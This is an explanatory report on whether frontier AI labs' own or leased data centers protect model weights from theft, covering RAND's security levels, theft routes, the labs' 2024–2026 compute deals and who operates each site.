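# Frontier AI labs and self-controlled data centers: does running their own sites protect model weights better?

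## What is being protected, and where frontier models run

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such systems can do. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their models run in data centers full of specialized chips. For years, other companies operated most of these sites, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon and Google, known as hyperscalers because they run cloud data centers worldwide at very large scale. Since 2024, all three labs have announced data centers of their own. People disagree about whether this makes their models harder to steal. A lab that runs its own site lets fewer outsiders near its models, but it also gives up the security staff of companies that have done this work for much longer.

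### Model weights

A thief would be after the model weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, interviewed about thirty experts from labs, government and the security industry for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the usual reference on protecting them.

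RAND concentrated on weights because they contain the results of all the expensive ingredients: the data, the algorithmic improvements, and computing that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief gets these results without paying for them. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but a competent thief might infer it from the weights themselves. The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to the stolen copy.

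A lab can revoke a stolen password, but it cannot take back stolen weights, which keep working on any suitable hardware. Once copies spread, nobody can find them all. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

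The defender's one advantage is the size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to transfer at ten gigabits per second, but nine days over a connection capped at ten megabits per second, which is long enough for someone to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would be ineffective and would cripple ordinary work. A lab's research ideas don't have the protection of size. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can convey some of them, so control over a data center does much less to keep such ideas secret.

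### From the training cluster to the inference servers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data center into four zones: computing, storage, access for users, and management for administrators. Model weights pass through the computing and storage zones and are exposed to people working in the access and management zones.

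The weights start out in the computing zone, where thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI calculation) keep them in fast memory packaged with the processor and adjust them step by step during training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice. The chips have to calculate with unencrypted numbers, so encrypting disks and cables doesn't protect the weights at this point. Confidential computing hardware can protect them by keeping data encrypted in memory and shut off from the machine's administrator during use. Without it, the people who can reach the weights include the lab's engineers, who work through the training code, and the staff of the system operator, the company that administers the servers, their firmware and the network. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that administrators use to restart and repair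 the machine remotely. It works independently of the operating system and can change how the server boots. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in these controllers, including some that let an attacker move on to the server itself.

Some training runs now span several data centers. The sites must exchange updates continually over long-distance links, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can intercept this traffic. Encryption in transit protects the traffic if the operator applies it to every link.

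The weights are also written to storage during training. Hardware in clusters of this size fails daily, sometimes hourly, so the training software keeps saving checkpoints, snapshots from which the run can resume. Each checkpoint combines the slices into a complete model, and a long run produces many of them. Storage systems can encrypt these files at rest, which protects them if someone steals a disk but does little against an administrator who can obtain the key. Controlling access to the keys therefore matters more here than controlling access to the disks. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways around a security system, and treats gathering all copies into a few monitored places as a precondition for many other controls.

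The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. The lab sends the encrypted weights to the inference servers, which decrypt them and load them into accelerator memory, where they stay while the service runs. Cohere, which provides AI models, warns its customers in *Security Model* that in ordinary hosting the infrastructure provider can read anything in the host machine's memory. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes an alternative in which the model stays encrypted until the machine passes attestation, and only then does a separate service release the key. Attestation is a signed report from the chip showing which hardware and software it is running.

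Inference also puts the weights in more places. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, inferred from the cloud regions offering Anthropic's model Claude that its weights sit in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centers. Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company extends the same protections to all its deployment environments, and declined to discuss particular partners. If Habryka is right, a lab could move every training run into its own building without reducing the exposure from inference.

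### Ways to obtain compute

Every data center has a facility operator and a system operator, which may be different companies. The facility operator runs the building, including the doors, guards, power, cooling and repairs. The system operator runs the machines inside it.

In a shared cloud, a hyperscaler does both and many customers use the same pool of hardware. The lab rents capacity and never visits the building. Both the hyperscaler and its other customers are a risk to the lab. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers breaking out of their own virtual machine into the host, and accelerators that still hold remnants of one customer's data in memory when the next customer starts using them.

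In a dedicated cloud cluster, the hyperscaler reserves machines or a whole site for one lab, which then doesn't share them with other customers. The hyperscaler still administers the machines, so the lab is about as exposed to the hyperscaler's staff as it would be in a shared cloud.

A neocloud is a younger cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips, such as Fluidstack, Lambda or Nscale. Neoclouds often put their machines in someone else's building, so a lab that signs with one may also depend on the building's owner, even though the contract may look like a hyperscaler's.

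A lab can instead lease all or part of a building and fill it with its own machines. The landlord then supplies power, cooling and usually guards, while the lab or a contractor administers the servers. If the lab owns the site, it can also do the landlord's work, though it may hire another company to do that work or to run everything, including the servers.

Ownership is therefore a poor guide to control. Security depends on whether a site is self-controlled, meaning that the lab decides who may enter and who administers the machines, whoever owns the building. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" among the users of a shared data center, the model's owner and the operator, each of whom needs protection from the others. A lab that operates its own site is both the model's owner and the operator, so it takes on the operator's power and responsibilities.

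### RAND's five security levels

RAND's report also supplied the scale people in the field use to compare defenses. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and for each class set a security level listing what a lab would need to stop it. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Some of the protections it adds |
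|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Best-effort encryption of weights; a cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Keys in a key management system; encryption in transit; guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, insiders | Dedicated machines for weights; software interfaces that hinder copying; sweeps for hidden devices |
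| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; output limits built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's security levels are more useful as a shared vocabulary than as a measurement. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while for SL5 RAND requires only that this claim be plausible. RAND says the lists are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and its experts agreed far more on SL1 and SL2 than on the higher levels. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would stop anybody to thinking nothing would seriously hinder a determined great power.

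They still affect the choice of site. At the lowest level, renting from a cloud provider is the physical security measure, and RAND advises organizations to rely on existing products because homemade ones would probably introduce new vulnerabilities. By SL4, critical protections must be built into hardware, which may require a different kind of data center. In a May 2025 talk titled *Security*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. No lab had confirmed this, and the guess is now well over a year old.

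Since 2024, most work has gone into the top level. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit with members from labs, government and data center companies, published a first draft standard in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years and up to $1 billion. It would confine the weights to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each stay within one physical facility, inside buildings modeled on those where American agencies handle secret intelligence. It also reports that the makers of chips now on sale don't include physical attack among the threats they design against. The draft deals first with measures that take years to arrange, including construction, because nobody can retrofit a building at short notice. These requirements favor a purpose-built site, which either a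 lab or a landlord could build.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for SL5 inference sites and argues that builders could carry it out today with proven technology. The design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It is still only a design, and it covers serving finished models, not training them.

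Official adoption has begun but has not gone far. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (2026) lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard", the SL5 draft and a government framework for AI data center security. But Guo and Tomlinson, writing the same month, saw no established standard specific to AI data centers. There is clear demand for hardware protections. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank the field's needs by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof module for holding weights came eighth.

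### Four routes to theft

RAND catalogued 38 methods of stealing weights and reported that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems. For the choice of operator they reduce to four routes: remote intrusion, insiders, physical access and tampered hardware. Money spent on closing one does nothing for the others. (A rival can also imitate a model by training on its answers to masses of ordinary queries, a practice known as distillation. That works through the public interface, whoever runs the building.)

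Remote intrusion means breaking in over a network, through unpatched software, a stolen password or a careless setting. Changing the system operator can improve or weaken security, because the operator decides how quickly to patch the servers and who watches the logs. But much of the intruder's route lies outside the data center. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had existed for more than two years. Moving LastPass's servers to another building would not have made that computer less vulnerable.

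A change of operator most directly affects the insider route. An insider is a person who misuses access given for work, and each company with such access enlarges the trusted circle, meaning all the people and companies who could copy the weights if they chose to and were not stopped. Whether a cloud provider's staff count as a lab's insiders is disputed. Anthropic's security commitments exclude "sophisticated insiders", people with access to the systems that process weights. Habryka argued that no ordinary reader would take this to cover employees of Amazon or Google, and that such a definition would include 2,000 to 3,000 people. An Anthropic colleague of Clinton's answered that it was a natural reading, and that more of these insiders would be inside Anthropic than outside it. They were partly counting different groups, because Habryka meant anyone able to get at the machines and the colleague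 meant people with authorized access to the weights. Moving to a self-controlled site would reduce Habryka's number, though the lab's own employees would remain insiders.

Physical access depends mainly on the facility operator, who hires the guards and lets in the technicians. Hardware fails every day, so people constantly handle the machines. Attack tools are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. A lab that takes over the building can choose and vet the guards and technicians, but it still needs them.

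Attackers can tamper with hardware before any operator switches it on. Guo and Tomlinson describe a supply chain that is concentrated, hurried and poorly secured. Malicious firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. A new operator may change who orders the servers and who inspects them on delivery, but it has much less influence over who makes the chips. Google and Amazon design some of their own accelerators, so a lab that leaves their clouds for a building with purchased servers exchanges one set of suppliers for another.

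## What xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic planned, built and rented from 2024 to 2026

At the start of 2024, all three labs trained their models on rented machines. xAI then built two campuses of its own, and in 2026 it began renting much of their capacity to Anthropic. OpenAI announced a $500 billion program in which partners did most of the building. It did not take up a campus of its own until the summer of 2026. Anthropic owns very little and has signed leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

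### xAI: a fast build and an unexpected tenant

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its first data center, Colossus, inside a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By xAI's own count the work took 122 days, and by September 2024 the site had 100,000 Nvidia chips. Musk gave speed as the reason. xAI had been renting from Oracle, and he argued that it could catch up with its competitors only if it controlled the construction schedule itself.

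A larger site, Colossus 2, followed nearby, and the original is now usually called Colossus 1. The two sites straddle the Tennessee-Mississippi border and have more than a gigawatt of computing power, according to the WIRED story *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. One gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 American homes. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, so SpaceX now owns both sites and signs the contracts for them.

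The largest of those contracts is with Anthropic, which announced on 6 May 2026 that it would use all of Colossus 1, a site it described as having more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, SpaceX told investors that the agreements covered capacity at both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX also wrote there that it was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, so Anthropic had rented space on the same campus where a direct competitor was building its newest model.

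SpaceX described the deal as a way to earn money from idle capacity, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg account that SpaceX ran into delayed links and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. Both explanations could be true, since capacity that a company can't use for its own training soon becomes idle. Either way, xAI built Colossus 1 for itself and a competitor was using all of it less than two years later, which shows that a lab that controls its own site can still decide to let others in.

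The terms changed within months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what each company told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total | $43.75 to $46.25 billion, through May 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, extending into 2029 |
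| Earliest date for giving notice | After the first three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, after March 2027 for the other |
| Length of notice, for either side | 90 days | 90 days |

A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters saw in late September still listed a ceiling of $84.5 billion, so the last large increase came within a few weeks. The new total is also a maximum, and either company can end the arrangement long before Anthropic has spent that much.

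Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. The notice clause lets SpaceX reclaim its capacity. SpaceX's lawyers told the SEC that if the agreements ended, it could easily pass the machines to other customers or use them for its own models. Under the October terms, the first agreement could end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May. Anthropic would then have 90 days to move its work elsewhere and make sure no copy of its weights remained on the machines.

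The 90-day exit clause also helped keep the contracts private. A company must publish a contract if its business substantially depends on it, and SpaceX argued that it could not depend on an agreement that either side could leave in 90 days. It gave investors a summary of the price, the capacity and the exit terms, but did not publish any terms about who may touch the servers.

SpaceX's argument has become harder to accept since then. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about $5 billion. The relationship is odd for both companies. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Musk had used those words about Claude on his social network in February.

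At a conference on 18 November, Musk said Anthropic had told him that it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that no contract for this exists and that Anthropic has announced nothing. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, so it would first have to build nearly six times that much. Musk says he would be surprised if SpaceX had less than 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

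### OpenAI: from Microsoft to Stargate, and from Stargate to Georgia

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019 until January 2025, when the companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal for Microsoft on new capacity. That same week, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in 10 gigawatts of American data centers over four years, with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank as its main partners.

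Stargate soon became a general name for sites that others would build for OpenAI. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle agreed on another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) reports that the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was partly running. Oracle was delivering Nvidia racks there, and OpenAI was using them for early training. In September OpenAI (2025) named five more sites, which brought the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. Oracle would develop the sites in Shackelford County, Texas, in New Mexico and in Wisconsin. SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy would work with OpenAI on the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas. Oracle's part of the plan exceeded $300 billion over five years.

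OpenAI had several new suppliers by then, but it used the machines at Abilene through Oracle's cloud, much as it had used earlier machines through Microsoft's.

OpenAI had also considered first-party sites, which it would develop itself instead of waiting for a cloud company to do so, but reports in 2026 said it had set the idea aside. According to 3DTested, an undated article that appears to be a copy of a trade-press piece, OpenAI could not finance its own data centers, so it took charge of the hardware inside other companies' buildings. The article credits The Information with the details. OpenAI had hired Sachin Katti from Intel in November 2025 to run its infrastructure division and make future deals follow OpenAI's own designs. A copied article is poor evidence on its own, but better sources are consistent with its account. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that OpenAI was on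 course to lose $8 billion in 2025 and $17 billion in 2026, and that it was developing custom chips and data centers to cut costs. Few lenders would give a company with those losses tens of billions of dollars for buildings on its own credit.

OpenAI then withdrew from projects in Britain, Norway and Texas. Insider.gr's *OpenAI*, citing Bloomberg, links the withdrawals to a wider effort to put OpenAI's spending in order before a possible stock market listing.

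OpenAI changed its plan again in July 2026, when its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* introduced Project Camellia, a campus near Savannah, Georgia, that OpenAI is "designing and developing" itself. The utility Georgia Power will supply 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032. The power contract runs for 25 years, according to CBS News' *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia*, and OpenAI agreed to give up as much as 1 gigawatt when the grid is short of power. Spiess's *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* reports that the project is not part of Stargate and that OpenAI must spend at least $20 billion to receive local incentives.

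Camellia only partly reverses the earlier retreat. Katti told Bloomberg that the campus would probably cost more than $30 billion, that OpenAI was looking for partners to help finance and develop it, and that OpenAI might operate part of it. OpenAI holds the power contract and controls the design, but others may provide much of the money and some of the staff.

A month later OpenAI signed a far larger deal of the older kind. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a 20-year lease for a campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy will own and operate the campus, and also plans to build a $33 billion power plant for it and $4.2 billion worth of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts of computing should start in 2028, and construction will continue through 2032.

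OpenAI's own credit was not enough to support this lease either, so Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. According to the Wall Street Journal, Nvidia also agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes the site, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell. Nvidia benefits because the campus should hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips.

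#### The campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates"

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI publicly promised the towns near its data centers that it would pay the full cost of the centers' electricity, report water use, and stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress after campaigning partly for curbs on data centers (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*).

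Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes OpenAI as making the promises for "the campuses we own and operate". That wording suggests that OpenAI already runs some campuses, but it named none, and The Indian Express's *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* describes the promises as applying to future ones.

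Most of OpenAI's known sites don't fit the description. SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus, and Abilene runs on Oracle's cloud. Georgia is the best match, since OpenAI is developing that campus itself and had already made several of the same promises there. Bass (2026), in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*, also reports that the new framework draws on measures from Georgia. But the link to Georgia is an inference. The campus will not receive power before 2028, and OpenAI may own or operate only part of it if it finds the partners it wants. The phrase is better read as a statement of intent than as a description of existing buildings.

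Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, conceded that voters' hostility to data centers might delay some projects. Local opponents disrupted at least 45 projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch, a research group. Texas, which has three Stargate sites including Abilene, elected a governor who wants an immediate moratorium on data center development.

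### Anthropic: a tenant almost everywhere

In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it would invest $50 billion in data centers in Texas and New York, with more to come. Fluidstack, a neocloud, would build the sites, which would open in stages during 2026. Anthropic wanted buildings that suited its workloads, and it chose Fluidstack because it could deliver gigawatts of power quickly. It also cited demand from its 300,000 business customers. The announcement does not mention security.

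Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American companies must file before they sell shares to the public, is better evidence of what followed. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026 and began trading on 19 November. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports, from the prospectus, that Anthropic's first dedicated facility started operating in 2026. Anthropic lists a Fluidstack company as a provider of both development and operations services, so Fluidstack's role continues after construction. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic will lease Google's chips for other data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana.

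In June 2026 the press reported leases under which Anthropic would run data centers itself. The arrangements it has disclosed since then work differently. On 10 August the Australian investment group Macquarie (2026) announced a company called Theseus Infrastructure with Anthropic and GIC, which invests Singapore's national reserves. Theseus will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements, at first mainly in the United States. Macquarie's funds and GIC own Theseus and provide most of the equity. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, observes that the partners gave no sums, sites or dates, so as of August Theseus was a financing arrangement with no announced data centers.

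The prospectus calls the wider strategy Anthropic Direct. Until now Anthropic has mostly bought computing as a finished service from a cloud company. Under Anthropic Direct it leases the chips itself and puts them in dedicated facilities. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites for Anthropic. Anthropic started signing these commitments around the end of September, and the rent comes to $125.2 billion over a five-year lease.

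The strategy also lets Anthropic commit to a building first, often years ahead, and choose the chips later, whereas a cloud contract combines the two decisions. Anthropic can run its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so a building it reserves now can use whichever are available when it opens. Anthropic spent $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but at the end of June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

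Press accounts of Anthropic's total commitments differ widely. Forlini calculated $542 to $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculated roughly $800 billion. Global Data Center Hub explains that the categories in the prospectus overlap and that Anthropic at first left the total blank. Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November put the total at about $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

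Much of this money pays for ordinary cloud contracts, in which the supplier provides both the building and the machines. The sums below for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, describes the Volta deal, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists the CoreWeave and TeraWulf deals.

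| Supplier | What Anthropic rents | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud computing | $111 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $31 billion |
| SpaceX | Nvidia chips at the Colossus sites, into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda | Nvidia chips, through 2033 and 2034 | Up to $86 billion |
| Volta | 133 megawatts in Norway, for six years | $10 billion |
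| CoreWeave | Cloud computing, for several years | $6.8 billion |
| TeraWulf | 401 megawatts in Kentucky, for 20 years | Not in Cape Fear Advisors' list |

The three hyperscalers account for $252 billion of the roughly $450 billion that the Journal counted in cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years. Anthropic must pay that $252 billion whether or not it uses the machines, so it will probably use them and keep its weights in hyperscalers' data centers well into the 2030s, however many dedicated sites it opens.

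The newer suppliers add to the number of places where Anthropic's models can run. Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips across its providers, which keeps costs down and makes it less dependent on any single supplier. This approach depends on having the models available at many companies' sites. A lab that wanted as few people as possible near its weights would instead use fewer suppliers and fixed locations.

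### Speed, power, credit and rivals

All three labs were short of computing, and this explains more of their choices than anything else. Anthropic told investors that customers had consistently wanted more than it could supply and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. It orders computing 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third went on serving customers, and most of the rest went into training and research. Peterson (2026), who added up Anthropic's deals for investors, expected its computing capacity to grow from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. To grow that much, Anthropic takes capacity wherever it can find it, including from a data center owner who has publicly insulted it.

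The labs chose different arrangements because each wanted the fastest option. xAI could move fastest in 2024 by building, because it had an empty factory and an owner willing to pay. Anthropic found it quicker to hire Fluidstack, and quicker still to rent Colossus 1, which was already running.

Power supply increasingly determines where the sites go and how long the contracts last. OpenAI's Georgia campus follows from a 25-year agreement with a utility, and its Ohio campus includes its own power plant. Some of Anthropic's power and building contracts run for 20 years, and it pays the market price for the fuel. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another company's power purchases. Global Data Center Hub regards power as the tightest constraint on Anthropic's plans and notes that the long contracts are a poor match for its chip leases, which last only five years. Anthropic will replace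 the machines several times under the same landlord and power supplier.

Other companies own much of what the labs use because the campuses are built with borrowed money, and lenders want a stronger guarantor than an AI lab. Nvidia took on that role in Ohio. A company created for the purpose borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on data centers it will not own, and Anthropic leases capacity in some of them.

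Anthropic could have bought a few campuses outright, so a shortage of cash cannot fully explain why it leases. It held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Leasing lets it reserve far more capacity with the same money.

This way of financing may also affect how the buildings are designed. A landlord who might need a new tenant has a reason to keep a campus suitable for anyone, while the draft SL5 standard calls for isolated enclaves, which are nearly the opposite. A guarantor such as Nvidia has the same incentive as the landlord, because it would lose money on a campus that nobody else wanted. The published terms don't show whether this has come up in negotiations.

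Of the reasons Anthropic gave, the closest to security is its dependence on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that they could put their own needs first when computing is scarce, and that they could "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements and use this against it. Anthropic Direct should reduce that dependence and cost less over time.

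Like the worry about theft, this one is about what suppliers might learn, but the information is commercial, such as how much computing Anthropic buys and when. A supplier could learn that from its own invoices, without access to the weights. Some of the same companies also remain partners under the new strategy. By Forlini's account, Google and Amazon are the second and third largest infrastructure partners of 2026, with $20 billion and $15 billion in potential financing, behind Broadcom with $42 billion.

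None of the three labs publicly gave the protection of model weights as a reason for building or leasing its own sites. In the Stargate announcement of September 2025, Oracle's chief executive called the infrastructure "secure", but he was describing his own product. In its November 2026 promises, OpenAI reserved the right to keep "legitimate security information" confidential. That exception is sensible because OpenAI also promised to publish construction plans and, according to Bloomberg, wants to publish standard data center designs that other companies can use. It gives some indication of how OpenAI means to protect its campuses, but doesn't explain why OpenAI wants them.

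Anthropic and OpenAI made choices that would have been hard for a lab that put protecting its weights first, which suggests that security did not count for much. Anthropic moved work onto a competitor's campus on terms that either side could soon end, and it has kept adding suppliers. OpenAI gave up its own sites when money was short, then looked for partners when it returned to them. Security may have counted for more in private than the press releases show, since companies write them for investors and neighbors and seldom discuss their defenses in them.

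The security of these sites will therefore depend on details that the labs and their landlords settle in private, above all who may enter and who administers the machines. They have little time left to settle these details for the largest campuses, because the strongest physical protections must be installed during construction and the sites in Georgia and Ohio should both start running in 2028.

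## Who owns, leases and operates each site

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described Anthropic's $50 billion program with Fluidstack as the first major data center project Anthropic had taken on directly, rather than through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google. But Anthropic owns neither the buildings nor the chips at those sites, and it pays Fluidstack for operating services. Calling a site Anthropic's "own" hides the fact that several companies have some control over the places where Claude runs. Splitting control of a data center into five roles and identifying who holds each one helps show who could copy the weights.

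### Five roles and what each can do to the weights

Owning the building alone gives little access to the weights, since a landlord who never enters the machine rooms can't copy anything. But the owner hires the builders, who could hide a device in a wall or cable duct, and often chooses the facility operator. A lease may also allow the owner to enter for inspections and repairs, or to lock out a tenant who stops paying.

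The chip owner has title to the accelerators and usually to the servers around them. It decides where to buy them, so the lab depends on the owner's checks for tampered parts. It also gets the machines back when the lease ends, along with anything still on their disks. Between purchase and return, it may have no contact with them. Some chip owners are shell companies that exist only to hold a loan and the equipment it paid for.

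The facility operator controls the doors and lets in the technicians. Jones (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers* that data centers need people on site to replace failed hardware and connect new servers. A technician could install a doctored part, plug a device into a server or walk out with a disk. An encrypted disk is useless without the key, so a running server is the better target, though reading its memory from outside takes special equipment and skill.

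Fluidstack (2025) expected about 800 permanent jobs at Anthropic's sites in New York and Texas, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centres* reports that OpenAI expects 2,500 long-term jobs at one campus in southern Ohio. Most of these workers will never touch a server, and the facility operator decides which of them can.

The system operator has the most access. It installs the firmware and basic software on each server, runs the management controllers and configures the network. Unless confidential computing prevents this, it can read the weights from the memory of a running machine and copy them without entering the building. It usually also keeps the logs that would reveal the copying.

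The tenant is the customer whose models run on the machines. It chooses which weights to send to a site and, if it manages its own encryption keys, when to release the keys. If a lab never releases a key to a site, the people there pose little risk to its weights, but it can't run its model there either. Before releasing the key, the lab can use attestation to check the server's software. Once the key is released, the lab depends on whoever controls the server to protect the weights.

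When one company holds several of these roles, fewer people are in a position to steal something on their own. But if that company both runs the building and administers the servers, its staff can open a machine and switch off the alert that this should trigger. If two companies split those jobs, staff at both would have to conspire to do the same.

### Who holds the roles at seven sites

Most of the ownership entries below come from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing through satellite images and company documents. Its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) covers OpenAI's sites, *Colossus 2* covers SpaceX's larger campus, and *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the loans behind the Fluidstack sites. "Unknown" means the available sources don't establish who holds the role, and "probably" marks an inference from the type of contract.

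| Site | Building owner | Chip owner | Facility operator | System operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | Probably SpaceX | SpaceX itself, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Abilene, Texas (Stargate) | Unknown; Crusoe built it | Oracle | Unknown | Disputed; probably Oracle | OpenAI |
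| Milam County, Texas (Stargate) | Probably SB Energy | SoftBank, once installed | SB Energy | Unknown | OpenAI |
| Five Fluidstack sites | A separate project company for each | AI XPV Platform | Probably Fluidstack | Unknown | Anthropic, through Fluidstack |
| Theseus sites (planned) | Theseus | Unknown | Theseus | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Project Rainier (Amazon) | Unknown | Probably Amazon | Unknown | Probably Amazon | Anthropic |

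The system operator has the most access to the weights, but every entry in that column of the table is either inferred or missing. OpenAI and Anthropic are listed only as tenants. SpaceX is the only company in the table that owns a site and trains its own models there, and it shares that site with others.

#### Abilene

Accounts conflict on whether Oracle or OpenAI runs the machines at Abilene, but the evidence for Oracle is better. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner of the hardware, OpenAI has described Oracle delivering the racks, and OpenAI uses them through Oracle's cloud. As late as November 2026, Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that partners such as Oracle were building and owned much of OpenAI's infrastructure, with the capacity dedicated to OpenAI. But according to the trade-press article copied by 3DTested, OpenAI takes charge of the hardware inside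 other companies' buildings, and in November OpenAI referred to campuses it "owns and operates" without naming any.

Both accounts could be partly right, because "operate" can refer to different layers of the same machine. Oracle may manage the firmware, network and repairs while OpenAI's engineers run everything above that. The lower layer matters more for protecting the weights: if Oracle controls the firmware, its administrators have to be trusted, however much of the daily work OpenAI does.

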